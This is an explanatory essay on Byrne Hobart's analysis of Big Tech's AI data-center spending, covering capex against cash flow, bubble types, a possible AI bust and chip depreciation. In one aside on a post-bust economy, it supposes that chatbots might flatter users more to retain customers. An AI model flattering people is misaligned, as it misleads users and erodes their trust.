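# Byrne Hobart on Big Tech's spending on AI data centers

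## Hobart, The Diff and the scale of the spending

Byrne Hobart is an investor and writer whose newsletter, The Diff, covers finance and technology. He and Tobias Huber wrote *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation*, published in late 2024, which defends some financial manias as a source of technical progress. The newsletter and the book are both relevant to the money Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are spending on chips, data centers and power supplies to build and run AI systems, one of the largest investment programs on record.

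Hobart has worked for Yahoo, digital advertising agencies and the hedge fund SAC Capital, now Point72. He says *The Diff* has more than 50,000 readers. One full weekday issue a week is free, and the rest are for paying subscribers. Much of his reputation dates from February 2023, when he pointed out that Silicon Valley Bank was technically insolvent. *Bubbling Up*, Arena Magazine's review of *Boom*, recounts that the run on the bank followed shortly afterwards.

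Hobart has a stake in the subject. Martin (2025), an investor who interviewed the founder of the venture firm Anomaly Fund, reported that Hobart and Huber were joining its next fund, which backs start-ups in weapons and other "frontier" technology. The Diff's *Software is the new Hardware* (2024) ends with a disclosure that Hobart was "long MSFT", meaning that he stood to gain if Microsoft's shares rose. He has also called *Boom* an exhortation meant to make readers quit their jobs and start something. None of this makes his arithmetic wrong, but he has published a case for bubbles and held shares in one of the biggest spenders, so he has reasons to look for the good that a boom may do.

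### The terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over the years the company expects to use it. If a company pays $30 billion for servers it expects to use for six years, its cash falls by $30 billion at once, but its profit falls by $5 billion a year. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, also falls by the full $30 billion at once. A company can therefore report a healthy profit and negative free cash flow in the same quarter.

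The spending also carries a cost of capital, which is the yearly return that investors and lenders require for the money they supply. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, puts the cost of an AI campus with one gigawatt of power at about $41 billion. If investors and lenders require a 10 percent return, the campus has to earn about $4.1 billion a year before it repays any of the $41 billion.

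The chips are used for training and inference. Training creates a model, and a company pays for it before the model has any customers. Inference runs the model for users, so its cost grows with use. According to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), the industry expects inference to become the larger source of revenue, though it is not cheap to provide.

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centers. Here the term refers to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, plus Oracle where a source counts five. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Capex guidance is a company's public forecast of its capital expenditure, usually given with quarterly results.

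### Four companies or five

The four companies spent about $225 billion on capex in 2024 and close to $400 billion in 2025. In January, their guidance for 2026 came to at least $640 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the guidance after the October results at $720 billion to $740 billion. The companies had spent over $515 billion of that by the end of September, which leaves more than $200 billion for the last quarter.

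The top of October's range was slightly below July's because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion. According to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the cut to other firms' delays in delivering capacity and said demand still exceeded supply.

Van Nieuwerburgh includes Oracle as a fifth company and gives totals of about $97 billion for 2020 and more than $400 billion for 2025, with a projection of over $800 billion for 2026. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, puts the same five companies' total at nearly half a trillion dollars for 2025. The difference is largely due to Epoch AI's inclusion of new finance leases, contracts under which a company gets the use of equipment now and pays for it over the following years. Microsoft's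 capex for the third quarter of 2026, for example, was $45.2 billion with finance leases and $39.4 billion in cash. Fitzgerald also counts leases, which probably explains why his figures imply about $250 billion for the four companies in 2024, while a narrower count gives $225 billion.

### When capex passed cash flow

For most of their history, these companies paid for their data centers with money from their customers and had plenty left over. Epoch AI estimated when that would stop by fitting growth curves to quarterly figures from all five companies' filings, from the spring of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to the start of 2026. Cash capex was growing at about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow at about 23 percent. At those rates, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow rises by about 38 percent a year (1.70 divided by 1.23), so companies that spend half their operating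 cash flow on capex will be spending all of it in a little over two years. Epoch AI projected that the two curves would cross around the third quarter of 2026. It presented this as a simple extrapolation, and changing the starting date for the cash-flow curve moved the crossing between the second and fourth quarters.

Capex overtook operating cash flow on schedule. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026, against operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. Capex had never exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011, and in the same months a year earlier it had been $143.5 billion lower. Ehsan's figures also imply that capex roughly doubled over the year while operating cash flow grew by a little under 30 percent. Both grew faster than Epoch AI's trend, capex by a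 much wider margin.

Even without Oracle, the other four companies had combined free cash flow of about minus $25 billion in the third quarter alone, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of brokers' research. Their cash capex had risen by 108 percent in a year, while their operating cash flow had risen by 10.4 percent.

The table lists Fitzgerald's record of guidance, Epoch AI's projected crossing dates, and each company's reported free cash flow for the third quarter. The last column comes from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

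| Company | 2026 capex guidance, January | 2026 capex guidance, October | Crossing projected by Epoch AI | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | about mid-2026 | –$33.5bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | about Q1 2027 | –$9.1bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | about Q3 2027 | –$2.1bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn | about Q3 2028 | +$18.6bn |

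Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative well ahead of their trend lines. A single quarter can mislead, though. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine in the third quarter, but its free cash flow would still have been about negative $4 billion without it. Amazon collects much of its cash in the final quarter of the year. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209 billion a year before.

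The companies have already changed how they fund their spending. Ehsan found that the five had cut share buybacks by 83 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet bought back no shares and raised about $12.4 billion by selling new ones and $29 billion in debt. Microsoft could still cover its spending but sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar issue since 2017. None of them is short of money. Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities when Phillips (2026) reported on its results in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. But Phillips argues that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it, and Meta's shares fell 7 percent that day. Alphabet's fell almost 13 percent a week later, the worst day in the company's history, partly because of slower growth in search advertising. S&P Global Ratings, whose forecast 王 cites, expects six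 companies (the five and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029.

### Two kinds of bubble

Whether to worry about outside money depends partly on what kind of boom this is. In *Boom*, Hobart and Huber classify bubbles by what the buyers believe about the future.

In a mean-reversion bubble, investors assume that the future will look like the present and borrow heavily on that assumption. The standard case is American housing before 2008, when lenders and buyers expected house prices to keep behaving as they had. When prices fell, borrowers had to sell to repay their debts, their sales pushed prices down further, and the losses spread through the financial system.

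In an inflection bubble, such as the dot-com boom, investors decide that the future will differ sharply from the past. Hobart and Huber write, in a passage reprinted in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, that Amazon "was not a better Barnes & Noble" but a shop with unlimited shelf space and enough data to recommend books to each reader. Investors mostly make these bets by buying shares. If the bet fails, they lose their money, but no lender forces them to sell, and the damage is less likely to reach the banks. Hobart and Huber also think such a bubble can help bring about the future investors expect, because each company's investment makes its suppliers' and customers' investments safer.

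An inflection belief does not guarantee the safer sort of financing. During the dot-com boom, telecom companies bet on a changed future with the kind of debt that *Boom* associates with housing. They borrowed to lay far more fiber than anyone could then use, and many went bankrupt. AI spending plainly rests on an inflection belief, and it also had the safer financing for as long as the hyperscalers paid for it themselves. The crossing puts that financing in doubt. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift toward joint ventures, private credit and special-purpose companies, in which the debt on a data center can be high while the reported debt of the company using it stays low. By *Boom*'s own criteria, then, the build-out of 2026 looks less like a pure inflection bubble than that of 2024 did.

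### Software with hardware's costs

In July 2024, when the four companies' capex was about a third of its present level, Hobart argued in *Software is the new Hardware* that the economics of the software business were changing. Software had been so profitable because nearly all its costs came early. Programmers wrote the product once and each further customer cost almost nothing to serve, so a company could cut its price as far as it needed to and still raise it later.

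Hobart says AI reverses this by making code cheaper to write but more expensive to run, because more of it runs inference each time somebody uses it. He compares the result to online video. Storing and sending a clip costs very little, but a site that earns even less per view from advertising loses money each time.

Code also becomes obsolete faster when programs are cheap to write, because companies change the interfaces between them more often and older programs stop being worth maintaining. Hobart compares this to equipment that loses its value quickly, such as AI chips, the bitcoin-mining machines of the mid-2010s and weapons in wartime. He wrote that what was cutting-edge two years ago "is basically scrap today". The two-year figure is disputed for chips, and Alphabet estimates the useful life of its servers at six years.

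Hobart expected software to have higher marginal costs, unpredictable replacement cycles and eventually lower rewards, so that the accounts of software and hardware companies would look more alike. But he did not conclude that software was finished. He noted that even the number of travel agents in the United States has fallen by only about 3 percent a year since 2000. And some software costs rise as programming gets cheaper, because each product has to connect with more and more others. He offered this as the reason Docusign employs so many people even though its basic service is easy to copy.

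The essay is about software companies and has little on data-center budgets, but its argument also applies to the hyperscalers, with consequences that Hobart did not spell out there. A company that needs new equipment to serve new demand has to guess that demand in advance, find the money, and earn it back before the equipment ages. Growth uses up cash before it produces any, and machines depreciate whether or not they are in use. The cost of capital, which mattered little to a business with few assets and plenty of cash, becomes part of the cost of every answer a model gives.

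The October 2026 results support about half of the forecast. These companies' cash flows have come to resemble those of heavy industry, but their profit margins have not. Google Cloud kept 36 percent of its revenue as operating profit while that revenue doubled, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, kept about 39 percent. Those margins may still fall, because most of the cost of the equipment bought in 2026 has yet to be recorded as depreciation.

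Meta is closer to Hobart's video site. Its management described Muse, the company's AI model, as "very compute-intensive to run", and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would let it turn a profit once revenue has grown. Alphabet now literally sells hardware, in the form of systems built around TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Paying for the inventory in advance was another reason its free cash flow was negative.

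## What an AI bust would leave behind

In *What Would the Aftermath of the AI Bust Look Like?*, published in The Diff in early August 2025, Hobart asked what would remain if the AI boom ended badly. He thought a crash would be normal, though he was not predicting one. He argued that every general-purpose technology (one with uses across the economy, such as railways or electricity) that proved useful had also, at some point, destroyed a huge sum of money through overinvestment. He thought people might well decide in a few years that AI was very useful but that the last $200 billion of capital spending could have waited.

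### Railways, telecoms and phones

Hobart's oldest example is the British railway boom of the 1840s, which used up 15 to 20 percent of a year's GDP over a few years. After the panic of 1893, bankrupt companies owned a quarter of American railroad mileage, and the United States now has less than half the track it once had. He estimates that the telecom boom of the 1990s wasted anywhere from 1.5 percent of GDP, based on the assets that companies wrote down, to more than ten times that, based on the fall in their market value. He treats mobile phones as an exception, because chip factories had other customers to fall back on and a mobile network in a developing country initially cost less than running a wire to every home.

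The British figure is, if anything, low. The mathematician Odlyzko, who has studied the railway manias, put the spending at the equivalent of $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the American economy of his day. If he meant the economy of 2010, when he was publishing on the subject and American GDP was about $15 trillion, that is roughly 27 to 33 percent of GDP. His figure covers about five years of spending and includes land and legal fees. Hobart's point about American track is weaker evidence of waste, because mileage kept growing until 1916 and much of the track that has since gone carried trains for decades before cars and trucks took the traffic.

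Railways are also a partial exception to his rule. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes an earlier British railway mania, in the 1830s, when investors spent the equivalent of about $2 trillion and made a profit. Hobart's "at some point" still holds, because investors lost money in the next mania. But a huge and wildly speculative build-out can be profitable, so history alone doesn't show whether the AI build-out will be.

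The $200 billion loss that Hobart imagined for AI is small compared with his precedents. It was about two-thirds of one percent of American GDP in 2025. A telecom-sized loss would have been at least $450 billion, or more than $4.5 trillion if measured by market value. The hyperscalers' yearly spending has nearly doubled since then.

In most of these busts, demand kept growing, but by less than investors had assumed. American electricity consumption had returned to its 1929 peak by 1935 and grew by 4.5 percent a year over the 1930s. In Britain, the railways' total revenue rose by more than half between 1845 and 1850, but their mileage rose by 160 percent, so revenue per mile fell by about 40 percent. Railway shares lost 64 percent of their value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Investors could have foreseen this, as Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient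 markets*, points to trustworthy figures from the time showing that demand would fall short.

Hobart thought AI had some protection from such a shortfall, because a product that can replace many others is unlikely to lose all its buyers at once. He compared it to land in New York, where high rents drove out the garment makers and meatpackers but more profitable businesses took over the space. Computing capacity can also move between uses, and a power plant can supply air conditioners or aluminum smelters if data centers no longer need its electricity.

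### From stalled models to cheap tokens

In his scenario, the big labs find that scaling laws no longer hold, or that the next step costs too much. These laws describe how models regularly improve as developers use more computing power and data. One lab might spend the money anyway and get a GPT-5 that people prefer to GPT-4o but won't pay extra for. (OpenAI released the actual GPT-5 that same week.) Existing models would still have plenty of new uses, but orders for data centers, electricity and the machines that print advanced chips would start to look like mistakes.

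Construction would not stop at once, because finishing a bad project can lose less money than abandoning it. Suppose a company is building a $10 billion data center, has spent $4 billion, and learns that the finished site will be worth only $7 billion. If it stops, it loses the $4 billion. If it spends the remaining $6 billion, it gets the $7 billion site, which reduces its total loss to $3 billion.

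In deciding whether to finish, the company compares only the money it has yet to spend with the value it will get. It is therefore not committing the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people carry on because of what they have already spent. If it had spent only $2 billion, it would need to spend another $8 billion to get the same $7 billion in value, so it should stop. The break-even point in this example is $3 billion already spent, assuming an unfinished site is worth nothing. A bust would therefore stop new projects, but many half-built ones would still go on to add capacity the market no longer needed.

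The rule gives less reason to finish a data center than a railway or power plant, because so much of the money goes on equipment that can be installed late in the project. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment. A company that has paid for the building and power supply but not the chips has spent less than a third of the total, and should finish only if the campus will be worth more than the remaining $5.6 billion. That value also depends on other companies, because if they all finish their projects, the extra supply lowers the price of computing and the value of every campus.

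Hobart called the result the "Great Token Glut". A token is a small piece of text, and providers usually charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. In the glut, hardware that companies had meant for training would go to inference instead. Many models would already be good enough for most tasks, so it would be hard to compete on general quality, and tokens would become very cheap.

In *What We'll Lose With AI*, published in The Diff in July 2025, Hobart estimated that the price of tokens at a given level of performance was already falling by about 90 percent a year, so the same money bought roughly ten times as many each year. He thought prices would probably keep falling even if every lab stopped making progress.

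The winners would be "wrapper" companies, which build products on top of general-purpose models. These companies usually fail either because the general model becomes good enough at their specialty that customers no longer need them, or because they pay more for inference than they can charge. Both threats would fade if models stopped improving while tokens became cheap. Hobart noted that the labs were themselves turning into wrapper companies, with products such as the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, so they could share in the gains even as their valuations fell.

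Use of AI would also keep growing after a bust, because people take time to learn what a tool is good for. Hobart compared this to office workers learning when to send an email and when to hold a meeting. He also compared models to people, who start with capable brains but no marketable skills and become useful through training. OECD countries spend about 5 percent of GDP on education, and much white-collar work also consists of reading and figuring things out. By analogy, he expected large gains from better prompts, better training of existing models and a better sense of which model suits which job.

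Hobart did not think everyone would be better off. A worker who became 3 percent more productive in a year could still lose a job to software whose users were improving by 4 percent. Chatbots might also flatter people more, because a company with nothing better to sell mostly needs to keep the customers it has. A company that expects to sell a better model next year wants customers who succeed and can afford it.

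The wider economy would slow too. Hobart estimated that growth in AI capital spending made up about 6 percent of the growth in nominal American GDP (not adjusted for inflation). He compared 2024 spending with 2025 guidance and assumed that most companies spend mainly in their home countries. He cautioned that such contributions always look large, because total growth is the sum of many gains and losses.

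By November, his main worry was what investors would do after a crash. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Byrne Hobart* (2025), he recalled that internet investments were out of favor for years after the dot-com collapse, and that a new social network looked dated when Mark Zuckerberg started one in 2004. Facebook could still begin in a dorm room, but AI needs far more money, so progress would stop if large investors stayed away.

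This makes the August scenario look less reassuring. A glut lets companies use the machines they already have, but somebody still has to pay to replace them. Cheap tokens would make that harder by limiting the revenue that might bring investors back.

### Kedrosky's objection

Like Hobart, Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT, thinks that AI is an important technology and that useful technologies attract too much money. He told the journalist Thompson (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, that Americans eventually abandoned about half the track laid at the peak of railroad building. Railroad companies kept building partly because each hoped to be among the few survivors, and Kedrosky hears the same hope from AI companies. He disagrees with Hobart mostly about how much damage a bust would do and how much of value it would leave.

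In *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, the economist Krugman (2025) raised the usual consolation that the telecom companies went bust, but their fiber stayed in the ground and eventually became useful. Kedrosky replied that AI would leave burned-out chips. Companies say they can keep the building and its power supply and put in new chips, but chips are 60 to 70 percent of the cost. If Kedrosky is right, the token glut would be brief, because it depends on the chips he expects to wear out.

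He also worries about the debt. When a special-purpose company borrows to build a data center for Meta or Google, investors look at the tenant's credit and largely ignore what goes on inside the building. Some contracts require a tenant that leaves early to pay the present value of its remaining rent. According to Kedrosky, some lenders don't mind if a tenant leaves early, since they get their money back sooner and can lend it again. Such lenders have little reason to ask whether anyone needs the data center. Talking to Thompson, Kedrosky called the build-out a "rational bubble", a finance theorists' term for when each participant acts sensibly but the combined result makes no economic sense.

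Kedrosky's figures for the economy are much higher than Hobart's. He told Thompson that AI capex accounted for 50 to 80 percent of American GDP growth, depending on the quarter and the source. Part of the gap probably exists because Hobart divided by a year's growth including inflation, which is much larger than real growth in a weak quarter. But Kedrosky also told Krugman that AI capex was probably running at over $1 trillion a year in the first half of 2025, about twice the worldwide total that the five largest spenders reported for all of 2025. Imports make the effect on GDP smaller still, because an imported server counts as American investment but not as American production.

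The spending is large enough to matter even without the higher estimate. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-center buildings at 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. If spending returned to that average, demand would fall by about 1.2 percent of GDP, though foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss.

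It is less clear whether the debts would then spread the damage. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, looked for fragile financing that could make a downturn worse and found little that would matter to the whole economy. Kedrosky's account of how lenders' incentives could spread losses is plausible, but there have not yet been enough losses to test it.

### How much of the scenario has happened

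The stall in AI progress that was supposed to start the bust has not happened. Kedrosky told Krugman in December 2025 that large language models had already reached a dead end and that progress outside software was leveling off. This part of his case has not held up, because models kept improving through 2026, in programming and well beyond it. Thompson (2026) recounts in *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived* that by April, Anthropic was holding back a new model, Claude Mythos, because it was so good at hacking.

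Orders have not fallen either. Klein calculates that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX were together spending on capex at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, three times the rate at the start of 2025. Graphics processors and memory chips were still scarce. Anthropic, which has mostly rented its computing power, told prospective investors that it was pursuing its own data centers.

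The industry has a shortage, not the surplus Hobart imagined. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* collects statements from executives who could not get enough equipment or power. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said chips might sit in inventory for lack of powered buildings to put them in. In February 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, expected no relief until 2028. Executives who sell chips and computing benefit from talking up demand, but their customers' revenue supports their claims. Thompson reported in March that Anthropic's revenue had doubled in two months after new AI agents came out, and that OpenAI was reportedly adding $1 billion of annualized revenue a week. Thompson had thought AI was a bubble but changed his mind.

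Kedrosky answered that this growth might be a "sugar high". Programmers were the first large group to adopt agents, and revenue growth could slow sharply once most of them had. He could still be right despite the shortage. The British railways' revenue was rising too, but their investors were ruined because mileage rose faster.

Competition has already produced cheap tokens without a bust. DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses a report by Carl Franzen that described DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, as close to the best at a sixth of the cost of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for the Pro version. Buyers can therefore find low prices while the companies running the leading models are short of capacity.

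For wrapper companies, only half of what Hobart described has happened. Their inputs have become cheaper, but the general-purpose models they compete with are still improving. The largest visible gains have gone to the labs, partly through their own coding products, while shares in several software companies fell so sharply in early 2026 that investors spoke of a "SaaS-pocalypse" (SaaS stands for "software as a service"). Those companies are mostly older than the wrappers Hobart had in mind, but they face the first of his two threats, a general-purpose model that improves until it can do what their products do.

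Investors have begun to retreat in a small way, starting with lenders. Krugman (2026), in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, reported in late October that the price of insurance against default had soared for several AI companies. CoreWeave's was by far the highest, and Oracle was also under strain. He predicted that local opposition to data centers and a lack of money would force companies to postpone or cancel many of their plans. New York State had introduced a one-year moratorium on large new sites, and officials had repeatedly refused permits for a gas pipeline to supply an Oracle project in New Mexico. The finishing rule doesn't help a company that isn't allowed to power its site, because the company can't choose to complete it.

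Krugman thinks a slowdown of this kind would be a good outcome, since it might let the bubble deflate before it bursts. It would also reverse the order of events in Hobart's scenario, in which progress stopped first and funding fell afterwards, leaving wrapper companies with cheap inputs and no stronger model to fear. If funding falls first, labs could run short of money for new data centers while their models are still improving and demand still exceeds their capacity. That would be closer to what Hobart feared in November than to the glut he described in August.

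## How long chips and power plants keep earning

Hobart expects computing to be cheap after a bust, but it would have to run on machines that companies bought during the boom, and several critics doubt those machines will be worth much by then. Like Kedrosky, the technology writer Ben Thompson doubts that chips will outlast a bust as fiber did. In the autumn of 2025, he wrote in his newsletter, Stratechery, that chips break down and better ones replace them, so the larger the share of spending that goes to chips, the less the boom may leave behind.

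Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the American housing collapse, thinks the short life of chips also makes current profits look better than they are. He believes chips are obsolete within two or three years, but the hyperscalers generally spread their cost over five or six. Fortune (2025) reported that he called this "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that Big Tech would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

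### Accounting life and economic life

A chip's accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the cost. Its economic life is how long running it remains better for the owner than switching it off or replacing it. The two can differ by years. According to DSHR's Blog's *Depreciation* (2025), bitcoin-mining machines had an estimated economic life of 16 months, but miners spread their cost over five years. After 16 months, almost three-quarters of a machine's price was still on the books, though the machine was no longer worth running.

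Burry's estimate is reasonable if he is right about the lifespan. A company that depreciates $100 billion of equipment over six years records $16.7 billion a year, but over three years it would record $33.3 billion a year. Understating depreciation by $176 billion over three years would therefore take about $350 billion of equipment. The five largest spenders put more than that into capex in 2025 alone, though some of it went on buildings. The accusation of fraud is harder to defend, because the companies publish the lives they assume and investors can recalculate depreciation with shorter ones. A longer schedule also moves the expense to later years without changing cash flow.

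Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on TBPN, a daily technology talk show, that Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Google had extended the useful lives of their equipment from between three and five years to as many as six. But Amazon shortened the life of some of its AI hardware from six years to five in 2025. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* quotes Amazon's reason, "an increased pace of technology development".

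Economic life matters more than the accounts, because it determines how much the equipment has to earn each year. If equipment costs *C*, lasts *n* years and has to return a rate *r*, then after running costs it must earn *C* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) a year. The table applies this formula to $100 billion of equipment at a 10 percent cost of capital.

| Working life | Depreciation per year | Income needed per year |
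| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $33.3bn | $40.2bn |
| 5 years | $20.0bn | $26.4bn |
| 6 years | $16.7bn | $23.0bn |
| 20 years | $5.0bn | $11.7bn |

With a three-year life, the first year's $40.2 billion covers a $10 billion return to investors and repays $30.2 billion of what they put in. Investors then earn their return on a smaller balance, and the third payment repays the rest.

The formula assumes a steady income, which is optimistic for chips because their rents usually fall as better ones arrive. If income falls by 20 percent a year, equipment with a five-year life has to earn about $38 billion in its first year to make up for earning only about $15 billion in its last.

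### Hobart's answer

On November 19, 2025, the hosts of TBPN asked Hobart about Ben Thompson's worry over chip depreciation. Hobart agreed that chips depreciate but said how fast depends on what companies build next. A chip that still works can become economically worthless because newer ones produce far more tokens per watt. If a bust slows the build-out, fewer new chips arrive, so the ones already installed lose value more slowly and have a longer economic life.

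Power supply would adjust more slowly. New plants and their equipment take a long time to build, and so few companies make gas turbines that they can require buyers to guarantee payment even for orders the buyers later regret. Plants ordered during the boom would therefore keep opening after the crash, which would make electricity cheaper and widen the margin old chips earn on inference.

Ben Thompson had already named power, along with chip factories, as an investment that would outlast the bubble. He quoted Microsoft's Amy Hood, who put the life of the company's data-center space and power at 15 to 20 years. Hobart added that long-lived power plants extend the useful life of short-lived chips.

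That link is important because most of the money goes to computing equipment. If the buildings and power supply last but the equipment doesn't, Ben Thompson's objection still applies to the equipment.

### What cheap power is worth to an old chip

A chip that draws one kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 at 8 cents each. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 that is never idle brings in about $24,000 a year. Electricity costs about 3 percent of that, so halving the price of power would save the owner only about $350 a year.

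*AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's technology policy center, points out that a chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than the inference it produces is worth. The H100's rent would have to fall by 97 percent before it failed to cover electricity alone. Cheap power would matter more in a severe glut. If the chip rented for 20 cents an hour, for example, 8 cents of electricity per hour would take 40 percent of the income.

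Until then, cheap power helps old chips mainly by letting owners keep them running alongside new ones. Suppose a data center has no spare power, so its owner must remove an old chip to install a new one. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, new computing equipment costs about $28,000 per kilowatt, so it has to earn about $7,400 a year over five years at a 10 percent cost of capital. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that CoreWeave's three- to six-month contracts bring in the equivalent of about $40,000 per kilowatt a year. An H100 brings in $24,000 and uses $700 of electricity. The owner would still scrap it, because replacing it would raise income by $16,000, more than twice what the new equipment needs to earn.

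With plenty of power and space, the owner could run both. That is the stronger version of Hobart's argument, though he put it in terms of power costs and margins.

The case for replacement also depends on getting short-term prices. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that five-year contracts pay only $9,700 to $18,700 per kilowatt. At those prices, replacing an H100 would lose money if the old chip could still earn $24,000.

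### What older chips earned in 2026

Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* presents the case that chips have a short life. Heat and electrical stress wear them out, and Nvidia's GB200 runs inference four to five times as fast as the older H100. In a later note on the secondary market, Princeton CITP proposed testing this with rental prices, which should reflect any strong demand for old chips. It thought the prices it could find did not support the industry's position.

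By that test, the critics were wrong about the H100 for most of 2026. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in March 2025 that once Blackwell, the successor to the Hopper chips that include the H100, shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". In October 2026, the earliest H100s had already lasted longer than Burry's estimate of two or three years and were still earning $2.74 an hour, many times their power bill.

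Chips older than the H100 are still in use. Goedecke, a software engineer, cites the head of AWS, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, the generation before the H100. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full capacity. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* calculates that Microsoft retired several earlier Nvidia chips seven to nine years after their launch.

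These examples are weaker than they look. The A100 came out in 2020, so AWS's oldest ones were less than six years old, and Microsoft may have bought some of its chips well after launch. DSHR's Blog also reports Burry's reply that a chip can be in use without being profitable.

Industry-wide revenue is partial evidence against Burry's view. Blockworks cites a report by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. But that $21 billion depends on the disputed depreciation schedules. If the companies had depreciated their equipment over three years instead of five, the charge would have been about $35 billion, roughly $10 billion more than revenue.

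Rents held up largely because demand did. Stephen Balaban of Lambda, a neocloud that still rents out fully depreciated chips, calls the critics "completely wrong", though he sells computing and would benefit if investors agreed. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* argues that he gives sellers too much credit, because old chips would rent for much less if coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex had not taken off. Nobody selling computing in 2023 could have known this would happen. A chip's life also depends on who uses it. MBI Deep Dives cites monitoring data in which identical chips lost value at rates that varied by 30 to 45 percent between customers.

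On TBPN, Hobart said he expected old chips to keep their value if the build-out slowed. In 2026 they kept it even though capex roughly doubled, because demand grew faster than the supply of new chips. A bust would test his view, because the drop in new supply would then have to make up for weaker demand.

Buyers of used chips were more cautious than renters. According to Marketstack's *Selling ice, pricing time*, used H100s had lost about 85 percent of their peak price even as rents rose about 20 percent going into 2026. Rent reflects how scarce computing is now, while a buyer has to guess what the chip will earn over the rest of its life. In mid-2026, John Arnold, a former energy trader on Meta's board, described the market as "backwardated", meaning that computing cost more for immediate use than for later delivery. That fits a widespread expectation that supply would catch up. Used chips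 may also be cheap because a buyer needs a building with power to run them.

Supply may have begun to catch up in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips over a few weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that Anthropic had returned chips it rented and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips by almost 30 percent. He also expects American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad to free more chips for customers in the United States. A few weeks of falling rents aren't enough to tell how long a chip will keep earning, but they show how quickly an owner's income can change when customers are free to leave.

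Chip rents were still higher than at the start of the year, while token prices had plunged. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that sustained profits are unlikely any time soon because companies are paying more to provide AI and charging less for it. Usage has surged, but spending has slowed sharply, and Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. If that continues, chip owners will eventually have to accept lower rents, since their customers can't keep paying more for machines whose output sells for less.

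### CoreWeave and Magnetar

CoreWeave's business depends directly on how long chips keep earning. Hobart told TBPN that the company is a bet on a narrow range of outcomes. If AI is a complete flop, nobody needs the chips. If AI transforms everything, another generation or two of chips, or a shift of inference to Google's TPUs, could leave CoreWeave's chips stranded. CoreWeave does best if people find uses for all the existing chips but companies don't build many more.

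The range turned out to be wider than that. New chips kept coming out in 2026, yet CoreWeave's shares roughly tripled over the year to April.

Its lenders are also less exposed to chip life than its shareholders. Friedman's *The GPU Debt Treadmill* describes the defense of the loans arranged by the hedge fund Magnetar. A special-purpose company holds the chips and the customer contracts. A customer with strong credit, such as Microsoft or Meta, commits to pay for five years whether or not it uses the chips, and those payments clear the whole debt by the end of the contract. The lender therefore doesn't need the chips to be worth anything in the sixth year, but the shareholders do, because they keep what the chips earn after the contract ends.

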